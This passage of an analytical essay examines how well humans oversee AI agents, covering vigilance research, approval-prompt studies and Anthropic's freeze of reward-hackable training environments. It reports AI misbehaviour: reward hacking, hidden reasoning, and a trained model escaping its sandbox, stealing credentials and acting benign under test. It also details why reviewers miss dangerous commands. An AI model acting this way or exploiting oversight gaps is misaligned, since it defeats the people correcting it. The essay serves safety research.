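Deming would have had some sympathy with this view. He warned against skipping inspection without evidence from past performance that even a factory's worst batches fall below the break-even share. When quality swings unpredictably to either side of that point, which he called a state of chaos, he thought full inspection was worth considering. Baudin (2017) describes much the same practice in manufacturing, where firms accept qualified parts from trusted suppliers without inspection but check every new part, and everything from suppliers they do not trust, until the situation improves.

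*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a further reason to lean towards checking. It models a person who checks AI drafts and needs five minutes on average to find an error, while each missed error takes up ten hours later. When errors are common, believing the AI to be ten times more reliable than it is wastes about 33 minutes per task, compared with only seven for believing it to be ten times less reliable. However, once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error, checking takes more time than it saves. The model also assumes that a reviewer who spends longer keeps finding errors at a steady rate, which a tired reviewer may not manage.

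Even for a process in a state of chaos, Deming preferred a cheaper alternative to inspecting everything. Under rules he credits to Joyce Orsini, a factory inspects every part only if a missed defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection. If the ratio is between 10 and 1,000, the factory tests 200 parts from each batch and inspects the rest only if it finds a defect. The ratio in the software example is about 267, in the middle range. However, the rules don't carry over directly, because a reviewer who catches 30% of harmful changes would find none in a sample of 200 about 30% of the time, even if 2% of the changes were harmful.

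A temporary rule can also turn out to be needed permanently. Papadakis examined manufacturers that followed Deming's criterion and saved money by inspecting everything. They planned to improve the process until they could stop, but several had not managed this after a long period and still needed full inspection indefinitely. A rule kept past its planned end date is an overcorrection only if the remaining risk no longer justifies it.

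### Anthropic's month-long freeze

Anthropic's freeze of April 2026 is harder to judge, because it was drastic, the risk was difficult to estimate and the human reviewers made mistakes. It concerned training environments, which are the tasks and automatic scoring that a model learns from by earning rewards. A flawed environment can reward a model for cheating, which researchers call reward hacking.

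By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to judge every environment the automated checks flagged, and problems accumulated faster than staff could fix them. In February the company had discarded three days of one model's training after seeing signs of reward hacking. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

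Anthropic then stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. The company flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It required each repaired environment to be recertified before it returned to training.

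With p at 10% and a catch rate of only 30%, review is worthwhile if the harm from a flawed environment is more than about 33 times the effort of checking one. There is reason to think the harm is large. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 80 real environments that they knew to be open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key, which it never did before this training. It looked well behaved in tests with no obvious score to chase, so developers could easily miss the damage later. However, the training concentrated the model's exposure to flawed environments, and many of the environments flagged in April had milder faults. The researchers were also studying a danger that their own company had spent heavily to prevent.

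Anthropic learned the 10% figure during the freeze, so that figure can't justify the original order. But in April the company already knew about the growing backlog, the discarded training and the leaked reasoning, which were good reasons to think that p was high and that the existing review could not keep up. A freeze also stops new work from arriving, whereas an order to review everything adds to the queue. Anthropic has not published how much it lost from the month's delay, so the case for checking the environments is stronger than the case for stopping every change while it did so. Still, the freeze does not look like an overcorrection given what the company knew at the time.

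In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. Anthropic does not say how often this happened. Suppose the automated checks flag 90 of 100 flawed environments and reviewers wrongly clear 10 of those. Only 80 get fixed, so human review has lowered the catch rate from 90% to 80%. The review may still be worth having, because without it every false alarm would keep a sound environment out of training. But giving reviewers more freedom to overrule the checks would make this problem worse, and Anthropic is instead tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

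## Why attention fails: long watches, rare errors and reliable machines

The value of a review depends on its catch rate, which depends in part on the reviewer's attention. Psychologists have studied three reasons why competent, willing people miss things. Attention can fade during a long watch. People search less thoroughly for something they rarely find, even at the start of a search. And people check a machine's work less carefully once it has usually been right. These problems need different remedies, because a rest can restore fading attention but doesn't make harmful items more common or reduce people's trust in a reliable machine.

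### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators hunting for German submarines missed more of them as a watch went on. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his results in 1948. Shalev describes his test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface, one step every second, and the observer had to report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps. Shalev reports 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 in half an hour. By either count, double jumps made up 1% of the pointer's movements or slightly less.

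Some observers watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first 30 minutes and then more gradually, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Shalev reports that the break restored performance completely.

Mackworth also tried to make observers more alert. In one version, a second display showed an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, and he told observers to be on high alert then and to expect more signals. This made no difference. In another version, observers waited for instructions by telephone, and after an hour a single message encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call lowered their performance overall, but detection rose sharply when it came. We can't tell whether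 the interruption or the encouragement helped. A manager who responds to an incident by reminding everyone to be careful is relying on something much like the advance warning, which had no effect.

Later experiments found that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. These figures are group averages, and Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) caution in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individuals rarely follow the smooth average curve, so a 30-minute timer would not match the moment when any particular person's attention slips.

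### What makes the fall steeper

In a 1995 meta-analysis, See and colleagues combined 42 studies covering 138 experimental conditions. According to the historical review *The vigilance decrement* (2025), they divided the drop in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of the random variation in the scores for each condition. The average result was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions.

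The size of the fall depended on how fast items arrived and on whether the observer had to compare each one with something held in memory. Raja Parasuraman tested both factors in an experiment published in 1979. In one task, listeners heard bursts of noise and reported any that contained a tone, which they could judge from the burst alone. In the other, they heard a series of tones and reported any that was slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Sensitivity fell only in the second task, and only when the sounds came 30 times a minute instead of 15.

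See and colleagues found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks, but the effect of speed depended on what people were comparing. When people compared a brightness or loudness with memory, the predicted fall in sensitivity grew from almost nothing at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. When they compared letters or digits with memory, faster presentation slightly reduced the fall. Commands and code are also symbols, so sending prompts to a reviewer more slowly may not keep that reviewer sharp.

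Signals that are faint, brief or unpredictable are also harder to keep detecting. Donald Broadbent, a leading attention researcher, concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time for signals that stay in view. This matters for reviewers because a pull request stays in view while they read it.

The evidence is mixed on whether performance declines when people monitor a more complex display. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people watched three displays at once and their performance fell from the first signal. Other experiments, with 6 to 36 sources and watches lasting several hours, found little or no decline. But the observers in these missed many signals throughout, so a steady catch rate can still be low.

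### Tired, bored or more reluctant to interrupt?

According to depletion theories, watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource faster than the observer can replenish it. Grier et al. (2003) point out that people rate vigilance tasks as demanding on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental workload. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* reports steeper declines in experiments where the watch also made demands on working memory. Sleep loss also worsens the decline.

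According to underload theories, watching gives people too little to do, so their minds wander. In studies that Hemmerich and colleagues review, people sometimes did worse on an easy watch alone than with a second task added. They also reported more unrelated thoughts as time passed, and did better when the task was more varied. High workload ratings do not refute these theories, because concentrating on something dull can feel like hard work.

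The effect of Mackworth's telephone call is hard to explain with the simplest version of depletion, since a phone call does not replenish anything. Newer theories therefore suppose that people keep their mental capacity but direct less of it to the task. In one version, they lose control over where their attention goes. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* tested this and found that vigilance and executive control declined together, although Hemmerich and colleagues describe the correlation as relatively small. In another version, people unconsciously weigh the benefit of carrying on against whatever else they could be doing. One experiment found a marked decline under both low and high mental load but none under intermediate load, a result that others have not always replicated.

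A different explanation is that the criterion rises while sensitivity stays the same, so observers become less willing to report signals they could still recognise. Craig, who reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978, argued that people begin a watch expecting too many signals and then adjust until they say "yes" about as often as signals occur. This explanation doesn't require fatigue, and it fits a reviewer who starts just after an incident, expecting frequent danger, and then sees one harmless action after another.

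The rival explanations are hard to separate because observers in these experiments make so few false alarms. Suppose a reviewer's true d′ stays at 3 while the cut-off k rises from 3 to 3.5. The catch rate falls from 50% to 31%, and the false alarm rate falls from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 4,300. An experimenter who shows 200 harmless items in each period will probably see no false alarms in either. Only the catch rate then appears to have changed, so the experimenter who applies the formula will wrongly find a loss of sensitivity.

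Thomson and colleagues made this objection in 2016 and tested it by asking people to spot words for four-legged creatures. For some participants they added a few words for other animals, which were easier to mistake for targets. Comparing responses to the targets with responses to only these lures, they found that the criterion had shifted but sensitivity had not fallen. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the literature. In 2021 McCarley and Yamani varied the strength of the signal and found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses, moments when a person fails to respond however strong the signal is. Another group applied the same method to a larger set of data and found lapses but not the loss of sensitivity. *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) supports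 the criterion explanation.

There is good evidence that reviewers' criterion becomes stricter and that their attention lapses, but it's still unclear how often their sensitivity really falls. Lapses are the most worrying of the three for reviewers of agents, because a clearer prompt doesn't help someone who isn't taking it in.

### Rare errors are easy to miss from the start

People miss rare things even when they haven't been watching for long. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images for a target and varied how often one appeared. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the miss rate rose from 7% when half the images contained a target to 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

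Missing rare targets in screening differs from the vigilance decrement. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that signals in vigilance experiments are fleeting, whereas a screening image stays until the reader chooses to move on. People who miss a rare target in screening could therefore have looked for longer. A common explanation is that they give up the search sooner and need more convincing before they report anything, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets stays the same.

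Later experiments have found the effect with letters, driving hazards, skin lesions, mammograms and X-rays of baggage. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers missed 40% or more of targets in some studies where 10% of images or fewer contained one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites findings of the effect in trained radiologists and American airport screeners, so expertise doesn't remove it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that prevalence in real cancer screening and baggage checks is well below 1%.

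Because of this effect, extending review from the riskiest changes to all of them can lower the catch rate, even if an organisation hires enough reviewers that nobody has to rush. Taken at face value, the 2005 miss rates imply that a reviewer checking 1,000 items would catch 465 of 500 harmful ones (93%) at 50% prevalence, but 7 of 10 (70%) at 1% prevalence.

The effect is hard to correct. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was to mix in bursts of trials with frequent targets and tell people how they had done, and it also raised false alarms. Both results are relevant to planting known errors among real items. The failure of paired searching is a reason for caution about rules such as Amazon's two reviews per change, but it is not a close test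 of them, because two engineers who review separately are not searching together.

The low-prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement may also share a cause, mind wandering. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, measured how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, people miss rare targets partly because rarity makes their attention drift, and more engaging work might reduce both effects.

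### Reliable machines and the people who check them

Reviewers know that an agent is usually right, which creates a problem Mackworth's observers did not have. Automation complacency means checking a machine less because it has usually been right. Automation bias means giving a machine's advice too much weight, which can lead people to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or to do something wrong because the machine recommended it. Grigorev's approval of `terraform destroy` resembles the second of these errors, though he might have made the same mistake if a human colleague had suggested it.

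Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on automation complacency and automation bias. They found that complacency appears when people have several things to do and the machine competes with their other tasks for attention. Both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The bias also occurs in teams, so adding a second person does not guarantee safety. They conclude that the two phenomena overlap and that attention is central to both.

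Reviewers can therefore become worse at catching errors as an agent improves. Each time the agent is right, the reviewer has a little more reason to trust it, and skipping a check usually does no harm and frees time for other work. When the agent does fail, the reviewer checks its work less closely than they would have checked a less reliable agent's. Much of this is sensible, because a busy reviewer should spend less time checking a tool that rarely fails. It becomes a problem when the reviewer trusts the agent with an unusual deletion because it has handled routine edits well.

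A reviewer's complacency reduces the safety benefit of a more reliable agent, but it has to be severe to cancel that benefit. Suppose an agent takes 10 harmful actions in every 1,000 and the reviewer catches 80% of them, so two get through. If a new version takes only five, the reviewer's catch rate would have to fall below 60% for more than two to get through.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made a broader argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses industrial plants and aircraft where designers automated whatever they could and left an operator to watch for faults. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that it is "impossible for even a highly motivated human being" to watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Automatic alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail,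 and an operator won't watch them well either if the alarms have worked for a long time. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "yes" on a prompt takes even less attention.

Bainbridge's deeper objection applies even to an operator who never tires. If engineers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for judging which of its decisions to accept. The computer also works faster and weighs more factors than anyone can follow in real time. And an operator who only monitors gradually loses the skill needed to take over, since that kind of knowledge develops through use. She feared that the early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Engineers who spend their days approving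 code they no longer write could lose their skills in the same way.

The argument about judgement is strongest when a person must keep up with a machine in real time, and weaker when the person can stop to test the result or knows something the machine does not. A reviewer who knows which database holds the customers' records can reject a command to delete that database without being a better programmer than the agent. The half-hour limit is less well supported than the argument about judgement, because a very large body of evidence from hospitals suggests otherwise.

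### A million mammograms

Reading breast X-rays looks like a task especially prone to the vigilance decrement. It is repetitive, cancers are rare, and missing one can be fatal. In England two experts read every woman's images, usually in the same order within a batch. If readers tire, the women at the end of the batch get two tired readers. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014) sets out a randomised trial of a simple remedy, in which the second reader takes the batch in reverse order so that the two readers are not tired for the same women.

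The trial covered more than a million women at 46 centres. The results, published in 2016, showed that reversing the order did not raise cancer detection. However, the median batch had only 35 women, so the readers may not have worked long enough to tire.

Many readers had gone through several batches in a row, so the group could study longer sessions. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed the decisions of 360 experts over up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. For most of them, that meant over two hours of work. Cancer detection did not fall significantly. The share of women recalled for further tests dropped from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th case, mostly because readers raised fewer false alarms. Readers also got faster, from an average of 74 seconds per case to 55.

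The same pattern appeared when the analysis compared only sessions of similar length. This check was needed because readers chose their own sessions, and careful readers might have worked differently from the rest. The pattern also appeared for both readers in the reversed batches, so easier cases at the end cannot explain it.

Their result is compatible with a small decline in detection. They estimated that the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five further cases, with a 95% interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 100 cases, that compounds to a fall of about 4% in the odds, and the interval runs from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. A study of 610,104 women in Norway reported a 5% decline in detection over the first 100 cases, along with a 19% drop in false alarms. The two studies therefore reached different conclusions from similar estimates. The Norwegian study could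 not count cancers that readers missed, and radiologists may have put difficult cases aside for later.

In both countries, readers seem to have become less willing to recall women as a session went on, the criterion shift that laboratory studies often find. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers began by recalling so many women that becoming stricter mainly spared healthy ones. Whether a stricter criterion does harm depends on how readily the reviewer flags cases at the start. Someone who already approves nearly every prompt raises few false alarms, so becoming even less willing to interrupt would mostly let harmful actions through.

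Other studies of people at work also found less decline in performance than laboratory studies. Airport screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks found as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes, although performance declined at one airport when bags came quickly. In another study, sixteen radar operators showed no decline. But Hemmerich and colleagues cite realistic studies of automated driving in which drivers became worse at detecting critical events. Unlike radiologists, drivers can't pause their task.

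Performance was steady, but screening still did not detect many cancers. It found 8,761 in the English data, and another 2,046 were found through symptoms within three years, though some of those may not have been visible at screening. Two specialists read each case, and each specialist read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. That is more expertise than most organisations could devote to checking an agent.

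### Is reviewing an agent's work a vigilance task?

It depends on the form of review. None of these studies tested people reviewing agents, so the table gives a judgement for each form.

| | Watching an agent's output live | Approval prompts | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Likely | Possible, mainly as lapses and a stricter criterion | Weak case |
| Low-prevalence effect | Likely | Likely | Likely for rare, serious faults |
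| Automation complacency and bias | Likely | Likely | Likely |

Someone who watches an agent's commands scroll past is in much the same position as Mackworth's observers. The agent sets the pace, and a harmful command may have run before the person finishes reading it.

An approval prompt waits for an answer, so the classic vigilance decrement for fleeting signals should be weaker. But prompts are short, repetitive and nearly always harmless, which makes lapses and a growing habit of saying "yes" more likely. The reviewer often has to compare the command with something held in memory, such as which files matter. People can take as long as they like over a prompt, but the agent controls when it appears, often while they are busy with other work. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in this situation. Measuring the size of these effects at real prompts requires direct tests of how many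 dangerous commands people catch.

Code review is closer to reading mammograms than to the clock test, because reviewers set their own pace and the code stays in front of them. It also requires reasoning, since a reviewer has to work out what the code will do, not just recognise a suspicious shape. A fully alert reviewer may still miss a fault because they don't understand the system, and a rest break won't fix that. Hours of hard thinking can also tire reviewers, but the clock test is weak evidence about that kind of fatigue.

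Code reviewers may be subject to the low-prevalence effect even though they find minor faults all the time. In the search experiments, adding frequent targets of one kind was one of the remedies that failed to help people find rare targets of another kind, so a reviewer who regularly corrects variable names may be no better prepared to spot the one change that leaks a password. Automation bias could easily affect code review too, since an agent can supply a fluent explanation of its own change, and a reviewer who reads it first may look for reasons to agree.

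A compulsory break every 30 minutes would be a reasonable precaution for people who watch agents live. The evidence doesn't support such a rule for code reviewers. Mammography readers made more false alarms just after a break, which suggests that the rule could even do some harm.

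## How well people catch dangerous actions in approval prompts

The research on attention suggests that people will miss a rare dangerous command among many harmless prompts, but it doesn't show how often. In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct test, along with data on how people handle prompts in their own work. At the time, the company was making auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automated reviewer.

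### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands.

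The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

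Testers did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. But even the early rate means that about five in six dangerous commands got through. If every tester had kept to 17%, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143. By that estimate, the decline within sessions accounts for only 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%, so shorter sessions and more breaks would have left most of the problem in place. (Some testers may have brought a habit of clicking "yes" with them, and a rest wouldn't cure that either.)

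The cause of the decline is unclear. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless prompts, so we can't tell whether they became worse at recognising danger or more reluctant to interrupt.

The table also shows that a human reviewer would add little to auto mode. If either could block a command, together they would have stopped 943, raising the catch rate from auto mode's 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, testers would have caught about 16 of the commands it missed instead of six. The commands auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

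Giving the person the final say could do much more damage. If auto mode had only flagged commands and the testers had then decided as they did in the study, they would have stopped only 137, or 13%. People would probably look harder at a command with a warning, but the study did not test that.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the clearly dangerous commands in the test probably favored auto mode, which Anthropic had designed to block irreversible and destructive actions. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do real harm. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what an engineer would catch on a live system that they know well. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure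 themselves. However, the result is strong evidence against assuming that ordinary users catch most dangerous commands as they click through prompts.

### Missing information and misleading appearances

A lack of information could explain many of the missed dangerous actions that fatigue can't. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv` and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so only the earlier steps reveal the problem.

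Volunteers who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. That fell to 43% for those who saw the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% for those who also saw the user's original instructions and a full log. A fourth group, which saw the same facts as the third but with a statement of what the action would do in light of the earlier steps, approved 24%. The difference between the last two groups was too uncertain to show that the statement helped, but the overall improvement was large. Tiredness probably doesn't explain the first group's mistakes, because nobody made more than 12 decisions.

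Better information also made people more cautious. The fourth group refused 14% of harmless requests, compared with 8% in the first. But caution alone would have raised the catch rate from 45% to only about 57%, not 76%. People also got better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, with d′, the signal detection measure of this ability, rising from about 1.3 to 1.8. The main drawback is time. The median decision took 33 seconds in the fourth group and 16 in the first. At the fourth group's pace, a session with 100 such prompts would need about 55 minutes of reading.

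People also overlook information that is already on the screen. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Players missed about a third of the threats overall, but only 12% of obviously destructive commands, compared with 35% of attempts to reach things outside the task, such as a file of login credentials. The threat players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever the project has defined under that name. A log just above the prompt showed that it would send data to an outside server, but 65% of players approved it. Yet 45% blocked `rm -rf dist/`, a routine command that deletes old build files. Many players seem to have judged commands by how alarming they looked.

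Whether people block an action depends on whether they mind it as well as whether they notice it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. In one group, 34 people approved or denied each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They blocked 60% of those seven actions. Only 21% of the group let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, but 88% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Approving the unrequested call isn't much of a mistake, because it would do little harm.

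The table compares these results with Anthropic's.

| | Share of actions that were harmful or unrequested | Share of those stopped | Share of other actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One action per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| scalex.dev's players | 34% | About 66% | Up to 59%, depending on the command |
| Yan's approval group | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45% | 8% |
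| Hossain and colleagues, consequences shown | 50% | 76% | 14% |

People did far better in the other three studies, where bad actions were common and judging them was the only task. The studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of rarity, but the pattern fits the low-prevalence effect. Approving prompts at work is more like Anthropic's test, because dangerous actions are rare and the user is trying to get something else done.

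### Prompts in everyday use

In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, since a user may reject a safe plan because they want a different feature, while a routine command gives them little to disagree with. But plans are probably also easier to object to, because they describe the agent's next steps in ordinary language and users see them when changing course takes little work.

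Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It isn't clear whether those are shares of all active users or only of those with rules, but even if it's the latter, about a quarter of active users have a rule that lets almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions also start with permission checks turned off.

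If dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions and people stop 13.6% of those in sessions with prompts, then prompts stop only about 10% overall, before counting any standing rules. Some people may turn prompts off inside a sandbox, where the agent can do little damage. But in the reports of damaged files that Zhong and colleagues collected, problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear (some cases involved both).

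Users describe themselves as fairly careful. When Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeats the point of being faster.

Experience also changes how people supervise. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step.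 That approach is sensible for bad edits, but intervention comes too late if the agent has already deleted a database.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026, using only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and that came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

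This comparison is weaker than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they are hard to interpret without knowing how often each mode gets flagged. For example, if the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions per 100,000 of each, and manual approval would look slightly safer. We also don't know how many of the harmful actions in manual sessions appeared in a prompt, since a standing rule could have let them through without one.

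### Thirty-six programmers with time to check

People might do better if they could inspect finished work at their own pace. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks each and a coding agent to do them. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a fault that the checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

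Participants readily identified the visible faults, which is unsurprising because a comment explained the problem and nobody could move on until the checks passed. They found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent faults (39%). They usually didn't suspect the 43 they left unfixed, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond what the study required, but often it was the wrong kind. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence that could expose the fault in 35 cases, and in five of these they didn't realise what it meant. Skill seemed to help, as beginners fixed 17%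 of the silent faults and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. An order to check everything would not have helped much here, because most participants were already checking.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had worked. The share of silent faults that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checking about as often as before but were better at recognising the faults. Practice may explain some of this improvement.

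Participants also seemed to check more carefully after a visible failure, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 that came after they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent faults before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). If the effect is real, the extra care that follows an incident could fade after a few good results, while the rule that people must check everything remains.

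### A model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers get worse with each item, sending them more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this possibility. An automated guard gives each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold run immediately, and the rest go to a person. Lowering the threshold raises the escalation rate, the share of actions sent to the person. The person's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on how many reviews they have already done:

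reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C)).

Load is the number of reviews so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. Up to C, the reviewer catches everything. Each review after that lowers reliability by two percentage points until it reaches a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 50% at the 50th review and reaches the floor at the 65th.

Turan applied the formula to 125 agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases. If all of them go to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the reviewer does the last 60 reviews at the floor, and 57% of the dangerous actions get through. Sending 80 of the actions (64%) gives the best result, with 42% of the dangerous ones getting through. Sending fewer makes the result worse, because the guard lets too many dangerous actions run without review. With a reviewer who has twice the capacity, 39% get through when every action is sent and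 22% at the best rate.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to measurements of people, so the model shows only that more review could reduce safety. That result also depends on how well the guard can pick out the actions that don't need review. Two-thirds of the 125 actions are dangerous by Turan's own labels, a far higher share than in ordinary work.

Anthropic's experiment provides a rough check on the model. Its testers' catch rate fell from 17% early on to 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline of about 70%. In the model, reliability from the 50th review onwards is 50% to 80% below its starting level, so the size of the relative decline is plausible. But two points can't confirm the shape of the curve, and the model's starting level, at which a reviewer catches everything, is far too high for these testers.

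If we scale Turan's whole curve down so that a fresh reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions, the best escalation rate is still 64%, because every review loses the same proportion of its value. But escalating at that rate, rather than escalating everything, only reduces the share of dangerous actions that get through from about 93% to 90%. For reviewers like Anthropic's testers, choosing the right number of prompts matters much less than raising the share of dangerous actions they catch when fresh.

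Other data on people don't settle the shape of the curve either. In scalex.dev's game, players improved over the first few commands and then got worse near the end, although an average run had only about 10 decisions. The game's author suspects that the clock running out may have caused the late mistakes. In Yan's study, the first group saw 18 prompts, including seven unrequested actions, and blocked 60% of those actions. A second group saw the same seven actions among only 10 prompts and blocked 54% of them. Turan's model with a capacity of 25 predicts no difference with so few prompts, and Yan's results show no sign that removing a few prompts makes people more alert.

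Reviewers of agents' code become more lenient over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in public software projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found rising approval of agents' code, with no clear trend for human-written code. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of code quality and can't rule out that the agents improved, in which case some of the extra approvals were correct.

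## What code review catches and how much of it a team can supply

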